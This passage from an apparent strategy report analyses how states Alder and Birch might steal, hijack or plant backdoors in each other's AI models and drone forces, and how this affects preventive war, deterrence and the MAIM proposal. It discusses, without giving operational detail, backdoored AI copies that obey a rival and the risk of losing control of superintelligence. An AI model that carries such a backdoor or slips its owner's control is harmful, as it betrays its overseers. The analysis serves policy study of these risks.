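Of the three compromises, theft gives Birch the asset most like a missile, because Birch can reveal a stolen agent without losing it. But the openness that helps with nuclear weapons doesn't solve Alder's problem. Alder could let inspectors into its data centres and publish a list of every copy it runs, but the list would still misstate the forces it commands if Birch had secretly taken control of some of them.

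Gartzke and Lindsay's main historical example is CANOPY WING, an American Cold War programme known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. According to those documents, the plans included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to send false orders to aircraft and submarines. The false orders would have been a hijack in this report's terms. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that the United States would have disrupted communications without also attacking the weapons, because the Soviet Union would have restored its links and prepared for war. The plan would therefore have worked only once, which gave the United States a reason to use everything at the same time.

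They also point out that a victim may react calmly to discovering the intrusion. It learns that the balance of power is less favorable than it thought, which might persuade it to seek a compromise. In their view, the most dangerous weaknesses are those a state doesn't know it should worry about.

### When to use an advantage that may not last

A hidden advantage can expire, so an attacker also has to decide when to use it. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev modelled this choice in *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014). They describe a cyber weapon by its persistence, the chance that it will still work later if left unused, and its stealth, the chance that it will still work after use. High persistence is a reason to wait until more is at stake, while high stealth is a reason to use the weapon straight away, since it will probably still work afterwards.

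Suppose Birch can use a fault only once. On average, nine months in ten bring a minor dispute in which using it is worth 1, and one in ten brings a major crisis in which using it is worth 10. If an unused fault has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each month, waiting for a crisis is worth about 4.7 on average. If the chance is 40 per cent, waiting is worth about 0.8, so Birch should use the fault in the minor dispute. Waiting becomes worthwhile when the chance reaches about 53 per cent.

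Birch should therefore time each compromise differently. A stolen model keeps working after Birch uses it but slowly becomes outdated, so Birch should run it at once and keep running it. A hijack may end when Alder next resets its keys, so Birch has to use it quickly or break in again. A backdoor can survive for months but may work only once, so Birch should save it for the worst crisis. Alder would then discover the tampering when it had the most to lose and the least time for repairs.

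### What an owner does when it suspects a theft

If Alder learns that Birch has stolen its weights but is not yet running them, Alder may want to attack before Birch is ready. This is preventive war, in which a side fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon argues that such wars happen because the rising side can't make a believable promise. It could offer to be generous in future to avoid an attack, but once it is stronger it has no reason to keep its word.

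Suppose the prize is an income of 1 a month, and each month is worth 90 per cent as much to Alder as the one before, so the whole income is worth 10. War costs each side 1. Birch needs a month to start running the stolen model. If Alder attacks now, it has a 0.7 chance of winning, so attacking is worth 7 − 1 = 6. If Alder waits, Birch can offer it at most the first month's income of 1. After that the odds are even, and in Fearon's model the rising side sets the terms. Birch would then give Alder only as much as Alder could get by fighting, which is 0.4 a month, or 3.6 in total at present value. Waiting is therefore worth at most 4.6, less than the 6 from attacking, so Alder attacks.

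The result depends on who sets the terms. If Alder could still set them after the shift, it would get 0.6 a month, waiting would be worth 6.4, and it would not attack. Alder does not fear a later attack by Birch in either case. Fearon stresses that a declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept from a stronger rival.

Birch could try to remove the danger by giving up the stolen model, but it can't easily prove that it has deleted every copy. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with a special processor that makes verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. With such chips, Birch might prove that it was running few or no copies of Alder's model. But rivals would first need to trust the chips, and Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might need to compromise only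 one device to extract a powerful model from the system. The chips would therefore be better at limiting how widely a thief used a model than at stopping the theft.

Fearon considers preventive motives more common than fear of an imminent attack. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's argument that every great-power war from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The nuclear age offers some contrary evidence. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack.

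Alder would also have little time for a preventive attack after a theft of weights, because Birch could run the model the same day if it had suitable chips. Alder would have longer if Birch still had to obtain the chips, but Birch would also be less dangerous without them. The pressure to attack would be greatest if Birch planned to use the stolen model to speed up its own AI research, because the benefit would build up over months and Alder would have time to anticipate it.

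### What an owner does when it suspects a hijack or tampering

An owner that suspects a hijack or tampering worries instead that its forces may soon stop obeying it. Fearon compares pre-emptive war, in which a side attacks because it does much better by going first, to a standoff between two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and both prefer peace to a gunfight, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to leave him alone.

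In Fearon's model, peace is secure only if each side gets more from it than it expects from attacking first. This is possible only if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by less than the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose Alder's chance of winning is 0.7 if it strikes before Birch activates the hidden fault and 0.5 if Birch moves first. The gap of 0.2 equals the combined costs, so no peaceful division is secure. If all Alder's copies shared a flaw that left it no chance after a first strike by Birch, the gap would be 0.7, far more than the costs.

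But this calculation probably overstates the pressure to strike first. Striking first helps Alder only if its forces keep working long enough to win, and Birch can send its signal as soon as it sees Alder move, so Alder has a good reason not to start a war with drones it can't trust. Alder could ground the fleet and repair it instead, but that would leave it weak for a while. Birch might attack during the repair, partly because it would lose its hidden advantage once the repair was done.

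Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. Even in 1914, when leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he finds none who thought this made war inevitable. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages shrink the range of possible deals and so make other causes of war more dangerous. For Alder and Birch, one such cause would be Alder's mistaken belief about its own strength.

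### A wargame about hacked nuclear command systems

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied how people behave under this kind of pressure by running a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an evenly matched rival. The game had a mild crisis and a more intense one. The researchers randomly gave some teams a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system, some a weakness in their own, some both and some neither.

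The researchers recorded whether teams used nuclear weapons, put them on alert, let lower-ranking commanders launch them, automated the launch or tried to destroy the rival's nuclear forces. This let them compare three predictions: fear of a weakness might make a state fire before it lost the ability to, uncertainty about what hacking can do might make states cautious, and confidence in a hack might make the state that had it reckless.

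The main danger came from teams that had a hack. Their confidence in it encouraged them to put nuclear forces on alert and to launch aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear weapons. Much of the earlier literature had expected fear to be the main danger, but fear did not give teams an immediate reason to fire first. Knowing about a weakness had a smaller but still worrying effect. It encouraged teams to hand launch authority to lower levels or to machines, which makes an accidental or unintended launch more likely.

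The hacks in the game correspond to hijacking or tampering, and we can learn little about theft from it. Applied to Alder and Birch, the results suggest that Birch's confidence in its hidden access is more dangerous than Alder's fear of it. They also suggest that Alder, if it fears losing command of its copies, might make the mistake of letting each one retaliate without waiting for orders. This would protect Alder against a broken chain of command, but if the copies have a backdoor, it would also give launch authority to copies that Birch can control.

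Overconfidence could also cause a war in the bargaining example. Suppose Birch planted a fault, Alder's latest retraining happened to erase it, and Birch doesn't know. Alder is now right that its chance of winning is 0.7, and it demands 0.8. Birch still expects 0.4 from fighting, so it refuses. The war uses up 0.2 of the prize because Birch is counting on an advantage it no longer has. Birch can't easily check the fault first, because a test might reveal it to Alder.

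The study used a game, in which people made imaginary decisions, because real cases are rare and secret. AI agents might judge the reliability of a hack better than these players did, or they might be just as overconfident. Nobody has shown which, but a similar game with AI players could provide some evidence.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think the ease of compromising AI systems could help keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They argue that a state that alone controlled superintelligence, an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, might dominate every other state. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger, so its rivals have a strong reason to stop the project in either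 case.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argue that stopping a rival's bid for dominance would be fairly easy, by methods ranging from covert sabotage to strikes on data centres. A state that expects this has little to gain from an open bid. They think that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. In Fearon's terms, sabotage or strikes of this kind are preventive attacks with smaller losses, aimed at a project instead of a country.

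Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that the arrangement would be stable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development. They argue that mutual sabotage works only while states can see each other's projects and reach them. Both conditions probably hold now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but methods could change. They rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They also list two advantages, which are that it slows AI development and needs little cooperation.

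Deterrence through sabotage requires a project to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, who might steal the model, but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage it. In RAND's five grades of attacker, this means stopping criminal syndicates while letting in the best intelligence services. Barnett and Scher treat it as an open question whether security will settle at that level. A developer that improves its security for ordinary reasons could unintentionally shut out rival states and weaken deterrence.

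Katzke and Futerman (2024) made a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, shortly before the MAIM proposal appeared. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A nuclear-armed rival would then see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. They suggest that having cyberattacks and conventional weapons available might even make an attack more likely, because the attacker would expect a milder response. An easy means of sabotage could therefore lead to war, even though it is meant to prevent one.

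*Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers these objections. It recommends that states clearly communicate how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow some transparency into them. Clear warnings would make a state less likely to mistake sabotage for the start of a general war, and an attack on a remote site would kill fewer people. Transparency would help rivals see that no forbidden project was under way, although it would also show them where to strike. The paper acknowledges that keeping the regime stable could require care. Its supporters can add that nuclear deterrence also relies on fear of a terrible war, and that the risk of escalation helps restrain both sides.

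The disagreement is largely about whether states can recognise a forbidden project in time. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a data centre can serve customers one month and train a military model the next. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the military benefits came gradually, rivals could keep up and winning a race would bring no decisive advantage, but that if they came suddenly, there might be little warning before the balance of power changed. They are more hopeful about detection than this suggests, because they expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian uses of AI.

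Katzke and Futerman see the danger of attack as a reason for states to cooperate. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it thinks the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would race either way. Fearon, commenting on a similar game, finds it hard to believe that two states would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only problem. The obstacle is verification, so Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to pursue superintelligence and to build ways of checking that everyone complies. MAIM would require less trust, but it relies on each side being able to damage the other's projects.

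### Which compromise could deter

A threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it and it still works once known. Theft meets these conditions better than hijacking or tampering, because Birch can tell Alder that it has the weights, or that it will copy any new model Alder trains, without weakening the threat much. Theft deters by giving Alder less reason to spend heavily on a lead that Birch can copy, not by punishing Alder, which keeps its own model. This works poorly against an owner with 16 times the thief's computing power, which would stay far ahead even after the theft.

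Hijacking is a poor deterrent, because a specific threat helps Alder find and cut off the hijacked copies. If Alder can't cut them off, it has to fear for its ability to retaliate. In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that weapons put a "premium on haste" if they reduce an opponent's ability to strike back, but not if they threaten its society and leave its forces alone. By this standard, a threat to take over Alder's retaliatory forces makes a crisis more dangerous, even if it frightens Alder.

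A fault that Birch has already planted by tampering with Alder's forces is hard to use for deterrence, because announcing it gives Alder a reason to search for it. Planting several faults would help. If Birch had planted ten, and each independently had a 20 per cent chance of surviving the search, the chance that at least one survived would be 89 per cent. But Alder could remove all ten at once by returning to a clean version of its model, which would mean using an older one.

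A threat to sabotage Alder's next training run does not have this weakness, because there is no fault yet for Alder to find. Birch can also repeat the threat for every new model. MAIM relies on this kind of tampering. It leaves Alder's existing forces intact, including its ability to retaliate, so it puts less pressure on Alder to strike first. Birch would still have to convince Alder that it could get into the training system, probably by damaging a run at some point. Alder would answer by improving its security, and the threat would weaken unless Birch kept finding new ways in.

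For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. The leaders ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets first. Such a strategy would conflict with MAIM, because a country that made its rivals too afraid to sabotage its AI projects would also remove the threat that is supposed to restrain those projects. It would also be least effective against well-hidden compromises, because a country can't punish a compromise that nobody has discovered.
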